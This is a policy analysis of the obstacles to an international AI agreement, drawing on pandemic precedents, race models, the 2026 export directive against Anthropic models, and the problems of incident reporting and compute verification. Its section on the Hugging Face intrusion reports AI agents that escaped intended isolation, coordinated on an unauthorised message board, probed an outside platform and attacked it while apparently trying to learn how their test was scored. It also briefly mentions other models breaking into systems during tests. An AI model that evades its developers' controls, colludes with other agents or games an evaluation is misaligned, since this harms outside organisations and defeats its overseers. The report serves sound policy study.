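*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure how much the prize matters. In Gan's model, AI companies endanger one another because they compete for commercial leadership and because each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. The model covers three companies from when AI can automate the work of machine-learning engineers until it surpasses the best human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this period lasts 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe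 to about 4 per cent.

Removing the competition for the prize first would close over 90 per cent of the gap between these two risks, but the figure depends on the order of removal. Averaged over both orders, the competition accounts for 65 per cent of the gap, or 44 per cent if full-speed development carried only a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. The result also depends on Gan's assumption that racing companies put half of their computing power into research. Shared danger and impatience cannot explain that much research in the model, so Gan sets the pull of the prize strong enough to explain the rest. The figures support the idea that wanting the technology makes cooperation much harder, but they do not measure how much real companies or governments want it.

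### Whether it helps to know how far ahead a rival is

During an outbreak, information about other countries is almost always useful. In race models, its effects vary more, depending largely on what the players can do with it.

Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge of capabilities increases the danger in many cases. In their two-team race, with capability ranging from 0 to 2 and enmity at its highest, there is no chance of disaster if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. The chance is 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A team that learns its rival is close in capability has a reason to take fewer safety precautions. With less enmity, full knowledge can be safer than partial knowledge.

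*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) argues that this finding depends too much on the assumption that the better performer always wins, and adds luck to the model. States that learn they are close still cut corners on safety, but states that learn the gap is wide compete less. The second effect is stronger unless a small lead nearly guarantees victory, so making capabilities public is usually safer than leaving each state to guess at its rival's.

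Emery-Xu and colleagues give examples of both effects from 1957. The Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without proving it had them, and American officials overestimated the threat. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In contrast, the Soviet satellite Sputnik was public proof of a small lead, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. These cases illustrate the theory well, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them for that purpose.

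Secrecy looks worse when players can respond to what they learn. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that firms can hide new models for a time before releasing them. A longer delay lets a cheater build a larger lead before its rival notices, so at moderate levels of risk the firms can sustain restraint only if the delay is short. Gan imagines that every company publishes its research findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Gan acknowledges that real companies would keep some findings back.

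These results are compatible if states can use information to judge how many corners to cut when they have no agreement, and to check each other's compliance once they have one. Sharing information would therefore be more dangerous before an agreement than after it.

Several studies suggest that trailing states have the strongest reason to take risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports this pattern among people who played a two-player race. However, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, that state will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

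A leader might also give the laggard a reason to hold back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement, because each side loses something by leaving. But when the rewards of leadership are high, it works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too wide nor too narrow.

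## What changes when private firms build the technology

Private companies build almost all American frontier AI, so the US government can promise restraint only if it can make those companies comply. Most models of an AI race omit this problem because they treat each state as a single player that can decide for itself to hold back.

In the pandemic, companies made the remedy and governments bought it. AI developers, however, make the hazard along with the product, so a government that wants to reduce the hazard may have to ask its own companies to give up some of the product.

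### How governments dealt with vaccine makers

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, a programme of roughly $18 billion to develop, manufacture and buy vaccines. It paid for production before anyone knew which vaccines would work, so companies could start early without risking much of their own money. Moderna received about $2.5 billion for development and its first 100 million doses. Pfizer took no development money but had an advance order worth nearly $2 billion. The government also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets it put its orders ahead of a supplier's other orders.

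During the COVID-19 pandemic, some governments restricted where companies could send vaccine doses. From January 2021 the European Union required companies to get permission before exporting vaccines, and in March Italy stopped 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia. India, home to the world's largest vaccine maker by volume, held back exports that spring as its own cases rose.

Governments had more trouble when they asked companies to give something up. In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed that the World Trade Organization (WTO) suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on COVID-19 products. Drug companies replied that the real shortages were of materials and manufacturing skill, and that a waiver would discourage future research. The United States backed a waiver for vaccines in May 2021, but the European Union and others resisted. By the time WTO members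 agreed on a much narrower measure in June 2022, the world had more doses than it could use. The measure made it easier for developing countries to produce and export patented vaccines without the patent owner's consent.

### Bargaining at two tables

The political scientist Robert Putnam, in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), described this kind of bargaining as a two-level game. A government negotiates with foreign governments at one level and with legislators, companies and voters at home at the other. It needs a deal that the other governments will sign and its own country will accept. Putnam calls the range of deals a country would accept its "win-set".

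Suppose the United States and China are negotiating a waiting period for safety tests before the release of any new frontier model. China insists on at least two months. American companies have enough allies in Congress to block anything longer than three. The two governments can agree on any period between two and three months. If the companies win over a few more legislators and lower the limit to one month, no deal is possible, even if the president prefers six.

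If the governments agree on three months, the United States still has to bind its companies by law or contract. Congress might never pass the law, or a court might strike it down. The United States would then break its promise unwillingly, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. Unlike a commitment problem, this involves no change of mind, so more trust between the two leaders would not solve it.

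The companies could also keep racing each other under the truce. A waiting period before release would not stop them from training better models and using them internally. A limit on training compute would leave other gaps. Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that developers can keep a training run just under a threshold, or use techniques such as fine-tuning afterwards to change what a model can do. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, so they would have reason to look for such gaps even if every Chinese company complied.

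Domestic politics can also help an agreement. Putnam's main example is the 1978 Bonn summit, where West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies and the United States agreed to curb its oil imports. Each government faced opposition at home, but each policy also had domestic supporters who needed foreign pressure to win the argument. An AI company that wants regulation could benefit from similar pressure.

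### Why private ownership may make cooperation harder

AI companies have spent, or promised to spend, enormous sums in the expectation that development will continue. Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in capital projects in 2026. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend as much as $740 billion, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports a larger total because it also counts Oracle, leases of up to 30 years and some spending unrelated to AI.

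AI companies' spending commitments make a pause in training expensive. Suppose a company pays $10 billion a year to lease data centres and expects new models to bring in $15 billion. If a treaty stops it from training those models, it still owes the rent, and an expected profit of $5 billion becomes a loss of $10 billion. Investors and lenders would have good reason to oppose the treaty. The real loss would probably be smaller, since the company could use the same data centres to sell access to its existing models.

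Companies can also influence what governments are willing to promise. The digital industry spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, over 50 per cent more than four years earlier, according to Chatham House. That figure covers far more than AI, but the EU set aside only €1 billion to implement and enforce its entire AI Act. Governments sometimes argue for what the industry wants. France and Germany, worried about competitiveness, persuaded the EU to weaken the act's requirements for general-purpose models.

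A company's interests can conflict with its government's strategy. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called American limits on chip sales to China "a failure" and said his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent (Fortune, 2025).

The most serious difficulty is that a company can publish a model's weights. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) notes that once weights are public, export controls work only at certain chokepoints. American law is another obstacle, since courts may treat publishing weights as protected speech. Thorlin's *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open models. Courts could therefore prevent a president from keeping a sincere promise to stop their release.

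### Why it may make cooperation easier

Because only a few companies develop frontier AI and supply its chips, a government that wants to restrain the technology has to bind only those companies. It can also find them, because a large data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and is hard to hide from the grid operator. Computing power is useful to regulate because officials can measure it before training begins, although it is an imperfect guide to how dangerous a model will be.

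Governments also have legal powers they can use without a treaty. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on the remote use of advanced chips (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, even if those data centres are in third countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The department issued the rule to protect American technology from China, but similar powers could help enforce an agreement with China.

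The pandemic offers some support for this view, because governments redirected vaccine supplies within weeks once they decided to. But until June 2026, nobody knew whether the US government could or would act as forcefully against a leading AI developer.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and cybersecurity. Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

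Ten days later the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not easily separate American users from foreign ones, it turned off both models for everyone (S&P Global, 2026).

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The company described the method as essentially asking Fable to read some computer code and fix its flaws. It said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that applying the directive's standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases.

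Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The government did not publish the directive or explain its reasons at the time, so outsiders could not judge which of the two accounts was right.

Two weeks after the directive, the department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

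The likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). That law allows the department to tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. Officials had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers, but never to cut off every foreigner from a commercial AI model. Kessler said the letter had not needed the review by other departments that an ordinary licence application receives.

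### Whether this amounts to licensing

What happened next is the strongest evidence that it does. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. In early July the administration reportedly approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from a progressive think tank, argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single one did, because other companies had seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank on the right, also describes the result as involuntary preapproval.

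The administration rejects this description. A White House official said it does not approve private companies' releases, according to a CNBC story republished as ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The text of the June order supports the official. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that the order stops short of formal licensing and could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they do not follow the order's pathway. Companies are therefore unlikely to regard the pathway as entirely voluntary.

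The American arrangement is better described as pressure backed by export law than as licensing. Under a licensing system, a company that meets published standards normally knows it may sell its product. American AI developers face some of the restrictions of licensing without that assurance. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the arrangement "the worst version" of licensing because it is arbitrary and applies only after a model is released.

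Groups with very different politics also worry about abuse of government power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any regulatory chokepoint will become a tool of political power. The Center for American Progress imagines the government giving one political party early access to a new model and denying it to the other. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Department of Defense when the directive arrived, which made the government's motives harder to judge.

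For international cooperation, the secrecy of the voluntary framework matters more than its label. The government showed that it could shut off a leading model within hours, but another country cannot rely on a power that officials use at their discretion and can reverse in less than three weeks. By October the administration had still not published the framework. A partner in an agreement would need to know at least whether it would prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments, and Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that nobody outside knew this.

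The directive also worked only because the models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. If the company had published the models' weights, users could have kept their copies. The framework that followed leaves out open models altogether, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

Companies might still come to prefer clearer rules. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, provided that Congress sets a fair and transparent process. Members of Congress have proposed several bills on frontier AI. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes an industry that had counted on a hands-off president and was now reeling, with some members missing the previous administration's approach.

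RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American restrictions could let Chinese rivals win. Companies that oppose restrictions for this reason should object less if Chinese companies face the same ones, so an international agreement could meet less domestic opposition than restraint by one country.

### China and its AI companies

The Chinese government has more power over its companies. It stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares in November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin, and fined its affiliate Alibaba about $2.8 billion the following year. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Beijing could therefore probably impose an agreement on its companies with less risk that a court or legislature would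 block it.

But a government with power over companies may not want to restrain them. The 2023 rules do not cover systems that a company develops without offering them to the public in China, so they would do little about a dangerous model still in the laboratory. DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese AI laboratories, grew out of a private hedge fund, so Chatham House's description of these laboratories as state-directed is too simple.

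The state can also benefit when its companies give away their models. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the release of free Chinese models to the strategy of the telecoms company Huawei. Foreign users adopt the free weights, then come to depend on the Chinese products sold alongside them. An agreement to stop publishing advanced models would reduce Beijing's influence as well as the companies' business.

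The difference in control could itself cause distrust. An American negotiator can plausibly say that Congress or the courts would block a concession, but a Chinese negotiator would find it harder to make a similar claim. If a Chinese company broke an agreement, Washington might assume that Beijing had approved.

### Which lesson about companies carries over

Governments had enough control over vaccine companies to move their own orders to the front and stop shipments at the border, so company power does not explain why they kept vaccines for their own populations. The June directive had a similar national bias, since it divided users by citizenship instead of by what they might do with the models. If Anthropic had been able to identify its users' citizenship, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a British hospital lost access.

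The lesson most likely to carry over to AI is that governments can take control of companies quickly in an emergency, but will use that control for national purposes unless they have already agreed to do otherwise. Stronger powers over AI developers would make an international agreement easier to enforce, but would not make governments more willing to reach one.

The success of Operation Warp Speed transfers less readily to AI. Its funding worked because companies already wanted to make vaccines. Governments could similarly place advance orders for tools that defend against AI-enabled attacks. Paying companies to slow AI development would be much harder, since the programme's whole budget would cover only about nine days of the four largest AI investors' planned spending for 2026.

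Open-weight AI models are easier to copy than vaccines. In the patent dispute, vaccine makers could argue that permission to copy a vaccine was of little use without the skill and materials to make it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model already has the finished product and needs only suitable computers to run it. Governments struggled to spread vaccines in 2021, but with AI they may struggle to stop dangerous models from spreading. Their power over a developer is most useful before it publishes the weights.

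## Two kinds of uncertainty: how great the danger is, and what others are doing

A government thinking of joining an AI agreement has to judge how dangerous AI is and whether the other parties will keep their promises. Koremenos's typology separates the first problem, uncertainty about the state of the world, from the second, uncertainty about behaviour. The two need different remedies, since inspectors may be able to confirm that a rival has stopped training a model but not that the model would have been dangerous.

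Welsh found that uncertainty about what others were doing did some damage to cooperation on pandemics, while uncertainty about how great the danger was did very little. Both are serious obstacles to cooperation on AI.

### Disagreement about the danger

When governments revised the International Health Regulations in 2005, they did not know when the next pandemic would come or which pathogen would cause it, but they had little reason to doubt that one would come. Epidemiologists already considered influenza and coronaviruses the most likely causes of a serious international outbreak, and HIV/AIDS and SARS had recently shown how much harm a new disease could do.

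AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so estimates of the danger rest on theory, laboratory tests and smaller incidents, and they vary widely. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with strong track records gave a median probability of 0.38 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3 per cent. The two groups debated for months, but their estimates barely converged. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported by Grace and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median estimate was 5 per cent for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

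Some recent estimates are higher. In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI that three Anthropic researchers had publicly estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Three people who chose to speak out are not a representative sample, and the two older studies predate most of the recent progress in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, think all such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy because there are no comparable past events to calculate them from.

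Disagreement on this scale matters because a difference of a few percentage points was enough to turn the racing game described earlier from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio and colleagues published in February, finds that AI systems show early signs of the abilities that loss of control would require, but not at a level that would make it possible. It also finds that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for proof may act too late. The report appeared before that summer's security incidents, which strengthened the evidence that AI agents can evade their developers' controls.

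The two leading AI powers also describe the danger differently. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while President Xi has said that AI must develop under human control. Public statements are weak evidence of what either leader believes, but neither can assume the other sees the same danger.

### Experiments with a hidden threshold

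Some kinds of uncertainty harm cooperation more than others. Scott Barrett and another economist, Astrid Dannenberg, tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They gave each student in a group of ten a €20 fund and 20 chips, ten worth 10 cents each and ten worth €1. Players could keep their chips or contribute them to a common pool. Each chip in the pool paid 5 cents to every player, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, a "catastrophe" cost each player €15. Players could propose targets and make pledges beforehand, but neither was binding.

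In one version, everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips. If every player contributed 15 chips, each would spend €6 and avoid losing €15. As in a stag hunt, nobody could gain by holding back if the others did their share, since even one missing chip would cause the catastrophe.

In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Suppose the pool already holds 120 chips. Contributing another €1 chip cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player who contributes it. The player also gets 5 cents back from the pool, for a total of 20 cents. The ten players together gain €2 from that chip. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which the group does best if everyone contributes everything, but each player does better by letting the others pay.

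The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Most groups that knew the threshold reached it, while most groups that did not know it contributed far too little. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, made little difference.

In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg then varied the range in which the threshold might lie. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range was narrow and almost always failed when it was wide, because a wider range lowers the value of each extra chip. If the range covers only ten chips, one more chip cuts the probability of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the player, more than the chip costs. With these payoffs, an extra chip is worth less than it costs once the range exceeds about 16 chips.

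### How far the experiments fit AI

Mengesha applies experiments of this kind to frontier AI, where nobody knows which capability would make a system impossible to control. He writes that cooperation collapses when people are uncertain either where a threshold lies or what crossing it would do. Barrett and Dannenberg's results support the first claim but not the second. If those results carry over to AI, governments could cooperate without agreeing on whether a catastrophe would kill millions or billions, but they would need a much better idea of what would set it off.

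In some ways AI is a harder case than the experiment. The students all knew that a threshold existed and had the same information about where it might be, whereas some governments may doubt that AI has one. The students could save only a few euros by contributing less, but a country that refuses to restrain its AI may gain wealth and military power. Generous players could also make up for a selfish one, whereas if a single careless developer can cause the disaster, one defector could undo everyone else's restraint.

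The small number of leading AI powers makes the problem easier, because each would bear more of the harm it caused. In the version of the game with a hidden threshold, each extra €1 chip was worth €2 to the group but only 20 cents to the player who contributed it. If only two players shared that €2, each could expect €1 back and would lose nothing by contributing, even without knowing where the threshold was.

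Governments could also set a limit of their own, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model. Wilkinson and colleagues, in their report for Chatham House, recommend agreeing on "red lines" before a crisis. An agreed limit would give governments something definite to monitor, but it would differ from the known threshold in the experiment. Students knew that leaving the pool even one chip short would bring catastrophe, whereas a developer who goes slightly past an agreed limit may suffer no harm, so the parties would have to penalize violations themselves.

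### Whether crises produce agreement

A serious incident might show how dangerous AI is if research cannot. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that lasting international rules more often follow a crisis than foresight. A crisis focuses attention, makes doing nothing politically riskier and temporarily weakens those who could block a decision. The opportunity passes once attention moves elsewhere, so Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to have draft treaties and emergency procedures ready.

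Their most encouraging examples come from nuclear safety and finance. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September states had adopted conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another after them. The financial crisis of 2007–08 destroyed more than $2 trillion in asset values. It led to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, and to the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. In both cases governments relied on institutions they already had. They negotiated the nuclear conventions at the IAEA, and central banks and the G20 led the financial response.

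The WannaCry attack of May 2017 led to less change. Within a day, the malicious software locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries and demanded payment to release them. It cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but few international rules followed, because no institution had the authority to make them. UN experts had already drawn up norms on what states may not do in cyberspace by 2015, so the attack can at most have strengthened them, although Wilkinson and colleagues also credit it with clarifying those limits.

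Wilkinson and colleagues treat COVID-19 as a cautionary case because it killed far more people than the other crises and affected every country, yet led to few lasting arrangements for handling similar threats. The World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member states meet, adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but Wilkinson and colleagues object that its most important provisions are either missing or non-binding.

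The history of the IHR also complicates their claim. Welsh credits HIV/AIDS and SARS with making the 2005 revision possible, so earlier health crises did produce binding rules, but many states then failed to build the capacities those rules required. A crisis may persuade governments to sign an agreement without giving them the money or the will to carry it out.

Three or four selected cases cannot show how often crises lead to agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that many do not, and mention climate change as another disappointment. More usefully, they identify conditions for success: harm to all the major powers, institutions ready to act, agreement about the cause, and officials with enough authority to decide quickly.

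### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from outside systems. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored (METR, August 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

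This incident was limited, but it fits the definition of a warning event because AI agents acted against their developer's intentions, worked together and harmed an outside organisation. It did not show that they could permanently escape human control.

OpenAI investigated the incident and published a technical report. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Outside security investigators later found that the agents had begun probing Hugging Face weeks before the main breach, according to The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026).

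American politicians reacted within days. By 23 July President Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation, and members of Congress had proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let federal authorities halt AI models. A bipartisan group of six House members also proposed compulsory security audits for the most powerful models (Reuters, 2026, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*). In September Hawley opened a Senate inquiry. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, November 2026, *California sues OpenAI*). By early December Congress had not passed any of the main bills on frontier AI.

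On 31 July the European Commission said it was in talks with OpenAI and with Anthropic, which had just disclosed that its own models had broken into three companies' systems during tests (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Two days later more of the EU's AI Act took effect. By late August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory move under the act (Borak, 2026, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The EU had adopted the law two years earlier, so the Commission already had these powers when the incident gave it a reason to use them.

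Much less happened between governments. According to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), the September summit between the United States and China produced the alert channel but no formal AI agreement. The timing suggests that the summer's incidents may have helped lead to the channel, though the two governments could have had other reasons for creating it.

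The table compares the intrusion with two of the crises that Wilkinson and colleagues studied.

| Condition for agreement | Financial crisis | COVID-19 | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to all the major powers | Banks failed in many countries at once | Every country suffered, but governments competed and blamed one another | Agents from one company attacked another company |
| Institutions ready to act | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | A WHO without powers of enforcement | The EU's AI Office, but no world body |
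| Agreement about the cause | Fairly clear | Governments disputed the origin of the virus | OpenAI admitted responsibility, but outsiders could not see all the evidence |
| Authority to decide quickly | Central banks had emergency powers | Each government made its own decisions | Regulators, legislators and courts acted separately |

By this standard, the intrusion was unlikely to produce a treaty. Like WannaCry, it led to domestic action and modest international contact. This gives some support to the advocates who predicted in 2022 that warning events would not make governments restrain AI, but a small incident is weak evidence of what would follow a disaster. The intrusion is better evidence that governments respond through the institutions they already have.

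### Experts and evidence after a crisis

The political arguments over expert advice in 2020 spread to the origin of the virus. In May 2021 President Biden told American intelligence agencies to investigate the origin and then asked the WHO for a scientific study, which China quickly rejected. By then a study could hardly look neutral, because any result would have embarrassed some government.

The argument over the Hugging Face intrusion was less partisan. Hawley, a Republican, cited researchers' warnings about extinction, and a Democrat asked OpenAI some of the sharpest questions. The company's admission also settled where the agents came from. But experts still depended on OpenAI for evidence. Hawley complained that it had "redacted many important details" from its report. The office of Rep. Casar, a House Democrat, wrote in a letter that OpenAI had failed to release the records he had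 requested.

AI expertise could still become partisan. Trump has already blamed "negative forces" for warnings about AI. If an incident threatened a national champion or an election campaign, politicians would have stronger reasons to choose experts for their loyalty.

### Why governments hide outbreaks

A country that reports an outbreak may suffer economically for doing so. On 24 November 2021 South Africa reported a new coronavirus variant, which the WHO soon named Omicron. The next day Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries, and many other governments followed. South Africa's scientists had helped the rest of the world, but the country's tourist industry lost business because of the bans.

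A country's temptation to hide an outbreak depends partly on the cost of reporting it and the chance of being found out. Suppose that a prompt report costs a country 10 units in lost trade and travel, while hiding the outbreak costs it 20 units if others find out and nothing if they don't. Hiding then pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 50 per cent. If other countries offered enough help to reduce the cost of reporting to 5 units, hiding would pay only if the chance of exposure were below 25 per cent.

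The IHR address both sides of this calculation. States must notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event may be an international emergency. The WHO can also use reports from journalists, doctors and other non-state sources and ask the government to verify them, which makes silence riskier. To make reporting less damaging, the rules require other states to justify any travel or trade restrictions that go beyond the WHO's advice. This protection is weak, and Welsh notes that states share an interest in not seeking compensation from one another for breaking such rules.

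The first weeks of COVID-19 tested this system.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Notices from Wuhan's health authorities leak online, and ProMED, an American disease-alert service, picks up the reports |
| 31 December | Wuhan's health commission announces 27 cases of pneumonia; the WHO learns of them from the press and ProMED |
| 1 January 2020 | The WHO asks China to verify the outbreak |
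| 3 January | China tells the WHO of 44 cases |
| 11 January | A laboratory in Shanghai publishes the virus's genetic sequence, a day before the government shares sequences with the WHO |
| 14 January | The WHO repeats a Chinese finding of no clear evidence that the virus spreads between people |
| 20 January | China confirms that it does |
| 30 January | The WHO declares an international emergency |

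China concealed only some facts about the outbreak. The most damaging delay was in reporting that the disease spread between people, because other governments might have prepared sooner had they known. Fear of trade losses probably explains only part of the delay. Local officials also had reason to avoid alarming their superiors, and on 3 January police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease. An international rule can change what a government gains by reporting, but it has less influence over a city official who fears for his career.

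In 2021 an independent panel recommended giving the WHO the power to investigate outbreaks itself. Member states did not agree to this when they met that May, and instead set up a working group to discuss reform.

### Why AI developers and governments keep secrets

AI developers face a similar choice. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that companies have commercial reasons to withhold information about what their systems can do and security reasons not to reveal their weaknesses. A company that reports an incident may also help customers, competitors and lawyers make a case against it. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion and then faced a Senate inquiry and a lawsuit. These were legitimate responses, but another company might conclude that OpenAI would have been better off saying nothing.

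The EU's experience shows how hard it is to write a rule that overcomes this temptation. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) explains that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion, as the act required, but that similar incidents in future might not have to be reported. In another case, known as RubyGems, the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but received no formal report (Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). By October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, amid doubts about whether the act covers models that escape from a test (Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

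Differences in reporting rules help to explain the difficulty. Under the IHR, a state must report a disease event that *may* become an emergency. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents", which it defines mainly by harm that has already occurred, such as a death or serious damage to property. A model's escape might therefore go unreported if it did no damage, even though it could be the best available warning of a worse one.

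Governments have their own reasons for secrecy. WannaCry spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency had kept secret for its own use until its hacking tools leaked. An intelligence agency with an AI system that finds such flaws would have the same reason to keep them secret. It might also hide how advanced the system was so that rivals did not hurry to match it. A government that hides an outbreak gains little more than time and continued trade, but a hidden AI capability can be an asset for as long as it remains secret.

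### How inspectors could check an AI agreement

If two countries agreed not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computing power, inspectors would have to know how many advanced chips each country had, where the chips were and what they were being used for.

Governments could start by counting chips. Because few companies make the most advanced ones, they could require manufacturers to register each chip and owners to report when they sell, move or destroy it. Inspectors would then compare the register with the chips they found. Chips that already exist are harder to trace. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is so uncertain that the difference between its lowest and highest figures could be enough for a major training project.

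Satellite images and electricity records can reveal the largest data centres. Inspectors could then visit them to count the machines, check serial numbers and install cameras or seals, but a count would not show what the chips were doing.

Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to check the work itself:

1. Each chip occasionally records a digital fingerprint of the model weights it is processing.
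2. The developer keeps a detailed log of every large training run.
3. Inspectors take a random sample of chips and check that their fingerprints match the log.
4. They repeat short stretches of the training on a trusted computer to confirm that the log is genuine.

Inspectors only need to examine a sample of the chips. If a developer used 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a secret project, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. This method assumes that the fingerprints are reliable, that the chips used for the project have recorded the secret work, and that the developer has not hidden those chips elsewhere.

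| Check | Feasible now | Not yet feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Registering new chips and auditing known owners | A complete account of chips already sold or smuggled |
| Inspecting data centres | Finding very large sites, visiting them and counting their hardware | Finding every small or well-hidden site |
| Checking workloads | Reviewing logs and interviewing staff, if the developer grants access | Tamper-proof checks that both sides trust and that reveal no secrets |
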